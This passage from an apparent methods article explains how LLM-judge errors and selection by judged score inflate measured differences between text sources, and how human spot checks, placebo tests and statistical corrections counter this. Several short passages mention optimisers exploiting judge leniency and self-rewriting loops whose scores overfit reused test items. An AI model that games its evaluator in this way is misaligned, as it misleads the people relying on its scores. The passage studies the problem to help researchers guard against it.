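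The registration has to cover more than the prompt. Thomas and colleagues' template includes the temperature, whether the model receives one text or several at a time, what to do with answers in the wrong format, and rules for deciding which new model qualifies. Waiting for a new model is practical for an academic study, but less so for a company that must decide this week whether to release a model.

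Researchers can already report results from a range of prompts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) uses 20 prompts with the same meaning for each dataset, half formal and half conversational, and measures how much the labels agree. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reruns a published analysis with many combinations of methods, including different prompts, and reports every estimate. Most pointed in the same direction as the original study. The choice of algorithm caused most of the variation, and the other choices added relatively little.

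Different prompts can give similar estimates that are all wrong. A researcher who fixed the strict, usual and lenient prompts in advance would report shares of 25%, 28% and 27% for "mentions family", but the true share is 40%. With each prompt, the judge misses some texts that mention family and flags some that don't. Counting these errors requires human labels. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that also rely on such labels.

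## Why picking descriptions by judged score exaggerates them

A system that proposes 60 descriptions and reports the ones with the largest judged gaps will usually overstate those gaps, even if nobody tries several prompts to find a favourable one. Some descriptions are selected because of a lucky sample of texts, and others because the judge's mistakes happen to favour them. Even without selection, squared distances and counts of many verdict patterns come out too high when samples are small.

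### Luck among many candidates

Suppose none of the 60 descriptions explains any of the difference between the two sources. The judge returns yes for 20% of texts in each source, and the researcher tests each description on 200 texts per source. The standard error of each gap in yes rates is √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) = 0.04. The largest of 60 independent gaps is on average 2.32 standard errors above zero, which is 0.093. If the total discrepancy is 0.50, the description with the largest gap appears to explain 19% of it.

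The overstatement is smaller when some candidates are really better than others, because the winner then owes part of its score to merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it that can be written as

expected overstatement = κ × noise variance ÷ √(real variance + noise variance)

Here κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It grows slowly, from 1.03 for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16 and 2.32 for 60. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, the top-scoring of 60 candidates is overstated by an average of 2.32 × 0.0016 ÷ 0.064 = 0.058. Paraphrases of one another tend to get similar judge errors, so a repetitive list exaggerates the top score only as much as a shorter list would.

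Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. When every round reused the same 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These tasks had known answers, so the excess didn't come from a judge.

Leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. To correct a top score, they redraw a smaller set of test items many times, rank the models again each time, and measure how far the winner's score on the redrawn set exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale the excess down to the full sample size. A researcher could correct a list of descriptions in much the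 same way by redrawing texts, but scoring the winner on fresh texts is simpler. In the example with 60 worthless descriptions, the winner's expected gap on fresh texts is zero.

### Errors that favour the winner

That holds only if the judge treats both sources alike. Suppose instead that its errors create a different false gap for each worthless description, and that these gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing the highest judged gap then selects for favourable judge errors as well as luck.

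| Texts per source | Winner's judged gap | Same judge, fresh texts | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.148 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0 |

Fresh texts remove the luck but leave a false share of 18% in the first row and 22% in the second. The remaining error is greater with the larger sample because the scores contain less luck, so the top-scoring description is more often the one on which the judge is most wrong.

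A judge's leniency contributes to this exaggeration only if it differs between sources A and B. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge was compared with human labels on 900 model outputs. It wrongly called 58 of them hateful and missed 19 that were. If the false alarms were equally common for A and B, they would cancel in the rate gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that an optimiser can exploit leniency because it is "a consistent direction of error", but for a rate gap it can exploit only the difference in leniency between the sources.

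Even with recent judges, selecting for high scores can favor candidates that the judge has overrated. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) ran a search that kept the programs with the best scores on visible tests and from a judge. On one of four tasks, more than 90% of the candidates scored well but failed hidden tests.

### Human and judged scores for the same descriptions

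The most direct evidence on selected descriptions is from 2023. In that year's work, Zhong and colleagues ran their system on 675 comparisons and got 3,296 descriptions that had passed the judge. They paid crowdworkers to check 21 of these and reported 13. The main text presents five:

| Description | Human score | Judged score | Judged ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants (Obama against Trump) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
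| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals (Trump against Obama) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Has an informal tone (errors of two language systems) | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| Mentions lack of legroom (reviews of two airlines) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Mentions children or family (happy moments of women against men) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.4 |

The appendix lists all 13, and the judge's score is higher than the human score for each one. The averages are 0.29 for the judge and 0.12 for people. The largest gap is for "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling", which scored 0.45 with the judge and 0.09 with people. If the total discrepancy is fixed, explained shares would be about two and a half times as large when based on the judge's verdicts as when based on the human ratings.

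Judge errors that don't depend on the source would have shrunk the gaps instead. Chance gains are also too small to explain the difference between the two scores. The p-values reported for the five judged scores imply standard errors of 0.015 to 0.027, so the best of 60 worthless candidates would gain only 0.03 to 0.06 by chance. The two scores differ by at least 0.10 for four of the five.

That leaves favourable judge error as a likely cause, but the two scores also differ in other ways. The judged scores come from the half of the texts that the system had searched for ideas, while the human scores come from fewer than 200 texts in the other half. Because there are so few texts, the five human scores are noisy, with standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.05.

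The crowdworkers also answered on a graded scale, from 1 for "certainly yes" and 0.75 for "likely yes" down to 0 for "certainly no". If everyone had answered "likely yes" for the texts that fitted and "likely no" for the rest, the human score would have been half the true rate gap. This could account for much of the difference, although the instructions discouraged neutral ratings by showing only examples with certain or "confusing" answers. Zhong and colleagues also trained the judge on averaged ratings of this kind, so it may have learned some of the same caution. Careless crowdworkers would have lowered the human scores further.

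The choice of cases had effects in both directions. Zhong and colleagues picked the 21 cases by hand, partly because the cases seemed likely to reach a small p-value with few texts, which favours high judged scores. They then dropped eight whose human scores weren't significant, so the average human score of all 21 was probably lower than 0.12.

Judged and human scores had a rank correlation of 71% across the 13, which Zhong and colleagues call "informative yet unreliable". But the 13 come from different comparisons, and a system has to choose among candidates for the same comparison. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this difference in a test with 5,000 prompts and four responses to each. A judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response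 with the highest judge score captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

Another experiment in the 2023 work is stronger evidence of favourable judge error. Zhong and colleagues had Flan-T5 propose eight descriptions of the difference between two groups of four texts, score them itself, and keep the best. They repeated this for 30,000 small problems and trained the model on the winning descriptions. On new problems, the average judged score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the average human score rose only a fifth as much, from 0.07 to 0.10. They averaged over randomly sampled descriptions, without picking the best, and drew the new problems from other collections of text. Lucky samples in training can't explain a gap on new texts, but the model could have learned to write descriptions that the judge overrates.

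Flan-T5 is a weak judge by current standards. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of human and judged gaps for the same selected descriptions with a judge from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from other tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimates of gaps were far from the human ones, but their hypotheses didn't come from a search for high judged scores. Kempf and colleagues used programs to confirm a few of their selected descriptions, and still call manual checks of important findings essential.

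A judge that usually agrees with people can still miss bad items. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models checked pairs of sentences in which one was supposed to be more acceptable. They agreed closely with the human majority, but flagged few of the pairs whose intended answer people didn't support, and a single person caught more of them. A model that checks proposed descriptions could have the same weakness, correctly accepting good ones but rarely rejecting bad ones. A newer judge probably narrows the difference that Zhong and colleagues found, but nobody has shown by how much.

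### Small samples inflate some measures without any selection

An ordinary rate gap for a description chosen in advance is correct on average, apart from judge error. Its square is not, because squaring turns negative and positive sampling errors alike into positive numbers. With n texts per source and judged rates p_A and p_B,

expected squared gap = (p_A − p_B)² + p_A(1 − p_A) ÷ n + p_B(1 − p_B) ÷ n

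For "mentions family", the judged rates are 38% and 24%. With 100 texts per source, the expected squared gap is 0.0196 + 0.0024 + 0.0018 = 0.0238, about 21% too high. The total discrepancy rises less. If the best classifier guesses A for 75% of A's texts and 25% of B's, its expected squared gap is only 1.5% too high. The description's share of MMD² therefore rises from 7.8% to about 9.4%.

A fresh sample of 100 texts would have the same bias. Subtracting an estimate of the two extra terms, using n − 1 in place of n, corrects it. The corrected figure can be negative when the real gap is small, and replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the bias. Collecting more texts also reduces the bias, and with 1,000 per source the excess is only 2%.

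The bias is much larger for measures that count patterns of verdicts. Ten descriptions, each judged yes or no, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose each description gets a yes on 20% of texts in both sources, independently of the others, so the verdicts have the same distribution in A and B. With 100 texts per source, many patterns turn up once in one sample and never in the other. The total variation distance computed from the counts is about 0.58 on average. If the real total difference between the sources is 0.50, ten worthless descriptions appear to explain 116% of it. Even with 10,000 texts per source, they would appear to explain about 20%.

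Scoring a trained classifier on new texts, as most researchers do, avoids this bias.

### Held-out texts

Economists call the separation between generating hypotheses and testing them a "firewall", a term Carlson (2025) uses in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. A researcher builds one by dividing the texts before the search begins, then using one part to propose and select descriptions and the other to measure the selected ones. If the researcher revises the list after looking at the second part, the final estimate requires a third part.

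Published systems differ in how fully they separate the data used to select descriptions from the data used to score them. Kempf and colleagues use a judge to accept or reject each description based on the responses that inspired it, then measure its frequency and accuracy on 500 held-out prompts. The held-out prompts remove exaggeration due to chance, but not exaggeration due to the judge's biases, because a judge scores the descriptions both times.

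Jiang and colleagues pick the 200 features whose frequencies differ most, summarise them in at most ten descriptions, and have the judge check these on every response in the same datasets. Luck hardly matters for their largest differences, such as the 46-point difference for Grok-4, but it matters more near their 1-point threshold. For example, one description they count as valid is that LLaVA 1.6 gives disclaimers about individual differences more often than Vicuna 7B, by 1.4 points. If about 5% of responses contained them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point with 1,000 responses per model.

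Carlson's method avoids judged gaps. It first tests around 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for differences between two groups, then has a language model describe the features that differ. A separate test on held-out texts measures how well each description matches its feature. A judge's errors can't create a gap this way, but a real gap can still be given the wrong description.

### Controlling false discoveries

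Held-out texts give each selected description a fair test, but testing many descriptions will still let some worthless ones pass by chance. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, three of 60 worthless descriptions would pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0008 here and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Carlson uses a looser standard, which limits the chance of k or more false positives, where the researcher chooses k.

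Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of k ÷ (number of tests) × the chosen rate. It keeps every finding up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. Zhong and colleagues applied the procedure to their 21 human-checked descriptions with a rate of 10% and kept 13. The threshold for the thirteenth p-value is 13 ÷ 21 × 10% = 6.2%, but the largest p-value among their 13 was 7.0%, so a strict application would have kept 12.

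In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model's own judgments determined what counted as a discovery, without false discovery rate control, between 40% and nearly all of the discoveries were false, depending on the search method.

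Madras and colleagues then used half of each method's queries to search and the other half to test the results. For the final selection they used a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when findings are related, as overlapping descriptions are. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36%. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by letting the number of hypotheses depend on how the search goes.

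These experiments counted a discovery as true if it replicated on new queries. But a judge that mistakes lists for honesty will make the same mistake on new queries, so a false gap can replicate perfectly. Checking against human judgment could expose such a gap. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), for example, counts an accepted hypothesis as false if experts reject it.

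### What a tiny p-value shows

A small p-value on the judge's verdicts is evidence that the judge outputs yes more often for one source. The described property or the judge's errors could cause this difference.

For the description of Obama's speeches, the p-value from the judge's verdicts was 2 × 10⁻⁷³, but the human score was less than half the judged score. For "vivid imagery", the p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁶⁴ from the judge's verdicts and 0.02 from the human ratings.

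Chance was a smaller problem in that system than overrating by the judge. For each of 675 comparisons, the system tested about 60 candidate descriptions in each direction, or about 81,000 in all, with a significance threshold of 0.001. Even if every candidate had been worthless, only about 81 would have passed by chance, which is 2.5% of the 3,296 that did pass. The threshold therefore limited the number of lucky descriptions, but it did not correct for the judge's overrating.

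Larger samples can raise the number of false findings. Suppose 10 of 60 descriptions have a judged gap of 0.14 that reflects a real difference, another 10 have a false gap of 0.05 because the judge's errors differ between sources, and the remaining 40 have no gap. With 200 texts per source, a gap of 0.05 is little more than one standard error and will seldom pass the significance test. With 10,000 texts per source, it is almost nine standard errors, so all 10 false descriptions pass along with the 10 real ones. Half the discoveries are false, although the procedure was set to allow 10%.

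Scoring the winners on fresh texts with a different judge removes the errors the two judges don't share. If the two judges' false gaps had a correlation of 0.5, the worthless winner's gap in the earlier example with 200 texts would fall from 0.091 to about 0.045, which is still a share of 9%.

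## Measuring the judge's errors with human labels and placebo tests

A researcher needs texts whose true labels are known to measure the errors that a second judge would not remove and check whether those errors differ between A and B. People usually label these texts in a spot check, and the texts form the *calibration set*.

### How to run a spot check

The researcher should draw the texts at random within each source, from the same pool that the judge scored, rather than pick difficult cases. For example, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a set of 245 items on which at least one of the tested judges gave a wrong verdict. Such a set helps to tell judges apart, but error rates measured on it would be far higher than those on ordinary texts.

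Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because it can sway their labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York. Some saw GPT-4's suggested labels and some didn't. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time. Experts are swayed too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the similarity between expert annotations and a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts saw the model's suggestions.

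Showing labellers the judge's verdicts can make a false finding look confirmed. The worthless description in the earlier example got a 24% share because the judge's specificity was 0.75 on A and 0.90 on B, but it truly holds for 20% of each source. If labellers who see the verdicts accept half of the judge's mistakes, their labels will give rates of 28% for A and 22% for B. The human labels will then appear to confirm a real gap of 0.06, half the size of the judge's false one.

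Labellers shouldn't know the source of a text either. Someone who knows that A is the newer, supposedly safer model may be quicker to see a safety warning in its answers. Hiding the model's name is easy, though the text itself may still reveal the source.

Each labeller should assess one description at a time, to avoid halo effects, and should get the same wording as the judge. The researcher then calculates sensitivity, specificity and J separately for A and B. Fiedler recommends reporting all three with confidence intervals before deciding whether one set of error rates can be used for both models.

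### Why overall agreement is not enough

Many studies report only how often the judge agrees with people. On the worthless description, the judge agrees with people on 76% of A's texts and 88% of B's, or 82% overall. Few readers would guess from the 82% figure that the whole 24% share is false.

The trouble is that disagreement adds the judge's false alarms to its misses, whereas the judged rate depends on the difference between them:

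judged rate = true rate + false alarms − misses

Here false alarms and misses are both given as fractions of all the source's texts. The table compares three judges on a description that is true of 20% of the texts in each source.

| Judge | Agreement (A, B) | False alarms (A, B) | Misses (A, B) | Judged rates (A, B) | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less specific on A | 76%, 88% | 20%, 8% | 4%, 4% | 36%, 24% | 24% |
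| Same errors on both | 82%, 82% | 14%, 14% | 4%, 4% | 30%, 30% | 0% |
| Opposite errors | 88%, 88% | 12%, 0% | 0%, 12% | 32%, 8% | 48% |

The first two judges have the same overall agreement with people, but only the first produces a false share. Reporting agreement separately for each source would reveal the first judge's problem but not the third's, because the third agrees with people equally often on both sources. The third judge also distorts the estimate the most.

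Published results also show that a judge can agree closely with human labels and still lead to wrong conclusions. In one of the tasks that Baumann and colleagues repeated, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% against the human labels but gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. They also found that passing a published test of whether a model can replace an individual human annotator didn't guarantee correct conclusions.

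### How many labels a check needs

Suppose people label 50 random texts from each source for "mentions family", and the judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 on both. Only about 20 of A's labelled texts and 10 of B's mention family, so the estimates of sensitivity rest on very few texts. The 95% margins of error are roughly

- sensitivity on A: 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 20) = ±0.18
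- sensitivity on B: 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 10) = ±0.25
- difference in specificity: 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 30 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 40) = ±0.14

Even if a check found identical specificities, the real difference could therefore still be about 0.14, which is enough to add 17 points to the explained share of "mentions family". For the worthless description, the specificities differ by 0.15, yet fewer than half of checks this size would find a statistically significant difference. A spot check of 100 texts that finds no evidence of bias is only weak evidence that the judge is unbiased.

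Halving the margins takes four times as many labels. With 400 per source, they fall to ±0.06 and ±0.09 for the sensitivities and ±0.05 for the difference in specificity, so the share could still be off by 6 points. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 to check 21 descriptions, or about $70 per description, using fewer than 200 texts for each and three crowdworkers per text. At that rate, labeling 400 texts per source would cost around $300.

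Small real differences require even more human labels. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system truly passes 2 percentage points more often than the old one, with a pass rate of 65%. A judge that is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's outputs reports a drop of 0.25 points. If sensitivity is near 0.90, measuring the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points would take about 1,200 labelled outputs from each version. Running the judge on more outputs doesn't correct the error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

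Even a fairly large check can be inconclusive, as Fiedler's results in mathematics show. An answer key supplied the true labels for about 430 questions per model. The judge Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.51 on Gemma's answers and 0.57 on Qwen's, but the interval for the difference included zero, running from 0.19 lower on Gemma's answers to 0.07 higher. Its sensitivity was also 0.06 lower on Gemma's answers, and that interval excluded zero. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge scored it 4.6 points lower.

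### Labelling more of the texts with a yes verdict

When a description is rarely true, a random sample contains few texts it fits. A researcher can find more of them by labelling a larger fraction of the texts the judge marked yes than of those it marked no. The labelled texts then no longer represent the source, so the researcher must weight each one by the number of texts it stands for.

Take 2,000 texts from B, of which 400 mention family. The judge says yes to 480 and no to 1,520. The researcher labels a random tenth of the yeses and a random twentieth of the noes. On average, this gives:

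| Verdict | Texts labelled | Mention family | Don't mention family | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| No | 76 | 4 | 72 | 20 |

Without weights, sensitivity appears to be 32 ÷ 36 = 0.89 and specificity 72 ÷ 88 = 0.82. With weights, we get the correct values: sensitivity is 320 ÷ (320 + 80) = 0.80 and specificity is 1,440 ÷ (1,440 + 160) = 0.90. Leaving out the weights is especially harmful if the sampling fractions differ between A and B, because the judge will then seem to treat the sources differently even if it doesn't.

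Researchers often check only the yes verdicts. They learn how many of those are right but not how many true cases the judge missed, so they can't calculate sensitivity or J.

For very rare behaviours, finding the misses is the hard part. If 2% of the 2,000 texts mention family, the judge misses 8 of them, which are scattered among 1,772 texts with a no verdict. Suppose that people label all the yes verdicts and 200 of the noes. They will most likely find no misses, one or two, and the estimated sensitivity will be 100%, 78% or 64% accordingly. Specificity is much easier to pin down, which is some comfort, since for a rare behaviour a difference in specificity distorts the gap most. (The best way to divide the labels also depends on how the researcher plans to correct the share.)

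### Splitting one source in two

Some tests need no human labels because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. The simplest is to divide A's texts at random into two halves and run the whole analysis as if they were two sources. The halves differ only by chance, so any gap between them is sampling noise.

*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) ran a placebo test on 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades. It shuffled the transcripts randomly between the two decades, so that any difference in word use was due to chance, and applied a standard test to every word. In most shuffles, far more than 5% of words came out as significant at the 5% level. The standard test treats every word as a separate draw, but a transcript that uses a word once tends to use it again. Tests on a judge's verdicts could produce too many false positives for the same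 reason if a researcher counts ten answers to one prompt as ten independent texts.

Splitting doesn't reveal source-dependent error, because both halves contain the same proportion of whatever misleads the judge. In the example with the worthless description, the judge answers yes for 36% of the texts in each half of A. With 200 texts in each half, 95% of the gaps between halves would lie within ±0.09. The false gap of 0.12 between A and B is outside that range, so the test would make the false gap look more credible.

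### Placebo descriptions

A placebo description is one the researcher knows is equally common in sources A and B. If the judge's labels show a gap between the sources that is too large to be due to chance, the judge's errors differ between them.

The easiest case is a property that no text in either source has, because every yes verdict is then a false alarm. The judge that over-reacts to numbered lists would show a gap of 0.15 between the sources. With 1,000 texts per source, the margin of error is about ±0.03, far smaller than with 50 human labels per source.

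If two models answered the same prompts, descriptions of the question can also serve as placebos. For example, "answers a question about health" should be true about equally often for both models, whatever their style. A researcher can also test the judge's sensitivity, at least to obvious mentions, by inserting a sentence about a sister into a random fifth of each source's texts and comparing how often the judge detects it between sources.

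A placebo has to be about as easy for the judge to apply wrongly as the description under test. Hardly any judge will wrongly say that a text mentions a volcano, so a gap of zero on that description doesn't show whether judge errors affect the gap for "weighs alternatives". It is therefore better to use a range of placebos, including vague and flattering ones, and compare the reported gap with all of theirs. A gap of 0.14 stands out if twenty placebos give gaps between −0.03 and 0.04, but not if several of them reach 0.12.

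The closest published tests come from other uses of judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), judges graded dummy exam answers that were always wrong, such as "Yes", "Sure" or a repetition of the question. Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, accepted a significant number of these answers, even though they agreed fairly well with people on real ones.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, showed judges two identical answers and asked which was better. Two Qwen models, each with two prompts, correctly declined to choose in all 102 cases. But a judge that always answers "tie" would also pass, so the researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the better of two different answers. Switching from the more lenient prompt to the stricter one lowered one model's success rate from 82% to 59% and the other's from 87% to 79%.

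Identical texts also have identical style, so this test can't detect whether a judge responds to style. In a smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B declined to choose between identical texts in all 40 trials. But it chose the same text in both orders for 27 of 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. A placebo test can detect source-dependent error only if its texts differ the way A and B do.

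### Checking with a program and rewriting the style

For a few descriptions, a program can supply the true label for every text. Kempf and colleagues used pattern matching to detect tables, and also to detect equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The equations appeared in 5.2% of the older Gemini version's responses and 11.1% of the newer one's. They compared only totals, but comparing the program's answer with the judge's on each text would give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each source without any human labels.

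A program can check the judge on tables, lengths and banned words, but not on "is evasive about risks". Even for "mentions family", a word list would miss "my old man" and wrongly include "a family of viruses". The program's results are still useful as a warning, because a judge that treats A and B differently on something as plain as a table is unlikely to be even-handed on evasiveness. Equal treatment on tables, though, doesn't show that the judge is even-handed on evasiveness.

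To test whether style misleads the judge, a researcher can have a language model rewrite all the texts in one style and then run the judge again. If the rewriting removes every numbered list, the list-following judge has a false-positive rate of 2.5% on both sources. The gap for the worthless description falls from 0.12 to zero, while the gap for "mentions family", which the same bias had inflated to 0.23, falls only to 0.155.

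Rewriting can change the content too. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* warns that restyling texts after people have labelled them can invalidate the labels, which were based on the original wording. It restyles existing pairs only if both answers came from the same model and the labels are objective. People should therefore relabel a sample of the rewritten texts, as Eiras and colleagues did for their restyled responses. The test is also useless for a description such as "is well organised", because the rewriting removes the property it describes.

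Another way to isolate style is to have one model answer the same questions in different tones. Jiang and colleagues did this to see whether their system could find the known differences, and the same design could test the judge. Descriptions of factual content should hold about equally often in every tone. If a quick human check confirms that the content hasn't changed, a large difference between tones in the judge's labels would suggest judge error.

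### When the human labels are wrong

The analysis so far treats human labels as correct. But labellers also make mistakes, which can bias the result as well as add noise to it.

Suppose the judge has its usual error rates on both sources, and the labellers have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, with mistakes unrelated to the judge's. A very large spot check would find:

| | True value | Measured on A | Measured on B |
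|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Errors in the human labels make the judge look worse than it is, and they make its miss rate appear to differ between A and B. Family texts are rarer in B, so a larger fraction of the B texts that people marked as mentioning family don't mention it. The judge correctly labels most of these as not mentioning family, but the check counts each of these correct answers as a miss.

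Mistakes that people and the judge share instead make the judge look more accurate. Zhong and colleagues raise a similar worry about their finding that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. Crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family may see family in texts that don't mention it. Averaging three crowdworkers' answers doesn't help if all three hold the same stereotype. Human and judged scores were also closer on this description than on the other four in the main text. That may be because the description is easy to judge, or because the judge has learned the same stereotype.

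Crowdworkers lack the knowledge to judge some descriptions. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms" in patients' reports of their drug use, which they say takes medical training to judge reliably. They limited their human check to descriptions that needed no expertise, so it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on the others.

Extra care doesn't resolve ambiguity. Whoever runs the check has to decide in advance, for example, whether a beloved dog counts as family, and give that rule to both the labellers and the judge. Dropping the texts on which labellers disagree, as Baumann and colleagues did, makes the judge look more accurate than it will be in use. If one source has more borderline texts than the other, dropping them also changes the rate gap.

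High agreement among people on a task doesn't show that the judge is safe to use there. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions from a model's labels. This wasn't a strong test, because they had removed disputed texts. Agreement was therefore perfect on most of the tasks for which they could calculate it, which left little variation to compare with risk. But even among the tasks with perfect agreement, the risk differed widely.

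### Having an expert review some of the labels

A common remedy for errors in human labels is to have two people label each text and ask an expert to settle some of the cases. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to use such labels without assuming that the ones the expert didn't review are correct. They build on design-based supervised learning, which uses a random sample of trusted labels to correct an estimate based on automated ones.

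Their method has three nested layers. Every text has an automated score, a random sample also has two human labels, and a random part of that sample has an expert's decision too. A statistical model first learns to predict the expert's decision from the human labels, the automated score and other known features of the text. Each text in the human-labelled sample then gets a corrected label:

- if the expert didn't review it, the prediction
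- if the expert did, prediction + (expert's decision − prediction) ÷ probability of review

Suppose the prediction for each text in a group is 0.7, and the expert reviews a random quarter of them. Unreviewed texts keep the value 0.7. A reviewed text gets 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.9 if the expert says yes and 0.7 − 0.7 ÷ 0.25 = −2.1 if the expert says no. These values make no sense as labels for single texts, but they correct the group's average. If the expert would say yes to only half the group, the reviewed texts average −0.1, and the whole group averages 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.50, which matches the expert's rate. A second step of the same form extends the result from the human-labelled sample to all the texts.

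Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 texts at a time and estimated how strongly the true label depended on a known characteristic, which is close to estimating a rate gap. They compared their method with using the automated scores alone, one person's labels, or standard design-based supervised learning with the two labellers' majority vote. Their method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The alternatives' estimates were 41% to 85% too small, and none of their intervals contained the true value. Majority voting failed because both labellers tended to mislabel the same difficult texts.

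Noisy human labels distorted the overall rate far less. Estimates based on one person's labels or the majority vote were off by less than 1 percentage point on average, presumably because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. A researcher who checked only whether the human labels gave the right overall rate would not have noticed that comparisons between groups were badly wrong.

Using only the expert's decisions also gave valid intervals. Keeping the other human labels reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest simulation and 10% in the realistic one, but by only about 1% in the hardest, where the labels were very noisy and there were few expert reviews. On about 116,000 real Wikipedia comments, some containing personal attacks, it reduced the error by about 15%. That test treated the judgments of a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth, so it shows that the method can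 recover a panel's view from partial data, but it doesn't show whether the panel was right.

The method fails if the expert reviews only the texts on which the labellers disagree, as happens in many projects. Texts on which both labellers made the same mistake are then never reviewed, and nothing in the data reveals them. Chew and Williams suggest having people label 10% to 20% of all texts and an expert review 10% to 25% of those, with more reviews for disagreements but always some for agreements. Projects must also record the probabilities of review, because the formula divides by them.

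The method treats the expert's decision as correct. When Chew and Williams simulated biased experts, the corrected estimates had the same bias. An expert who shares the labellers' stereotype about women and family will therefore confirm it.

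## Correcting the explained share and its margin of error

The human labels used to measure the judge's errors can also be used to correct for them. Every correction combines a small set of human-labelled texts with a much larger set of the judge's verdicts. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the judge's errors.

Suppose people label 200 random texts from each source for "mentions family". The judge has also given verdicts on so many other texts that sampling noise in its yes rates, 38% for A and 24% for B, is negligible. On average, the labelled texts divide like this:

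| Source | Family, verdict yes | Family, verdict no | Other, verdict yes | Other, verdict no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 16 | 12 | 108 |
| B | 32 | 8 | 16 | 144 |

### Undoing the error rates

The oldest correction takes the formula for the judged rate and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

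The separate version estimates each source's error rates from that source's own labels. On A, the sensitivity is 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 12 ÷ 120 = 0.10, so the corrected rate is (0.38 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.40. The same steps give 0.20 for B. The gap is 0.20 and the share is 40%.

The shared version uses one set of error rates for both sources. The false-positive rate then cancels, and only J is left:

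corrected gap = judged gap ÷ J = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20

A company that has labelled its old model's answers could correct the comparison with every later model without paying for more labels.

The margin of error has to include the noise in the error rates as well as in the verdicts. For one source, Lee and colleagues use

variance = [ p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + r² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ m₁ ] ÷ J²

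Here p is the judged rate over n verdicts, r is the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled texts for which the description is true and false. The first term approaches zero as n grows. To keep the interval reliable when labels are few, they add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each type of labelled text. In their simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few rates where false alarms and misses cancelled out.

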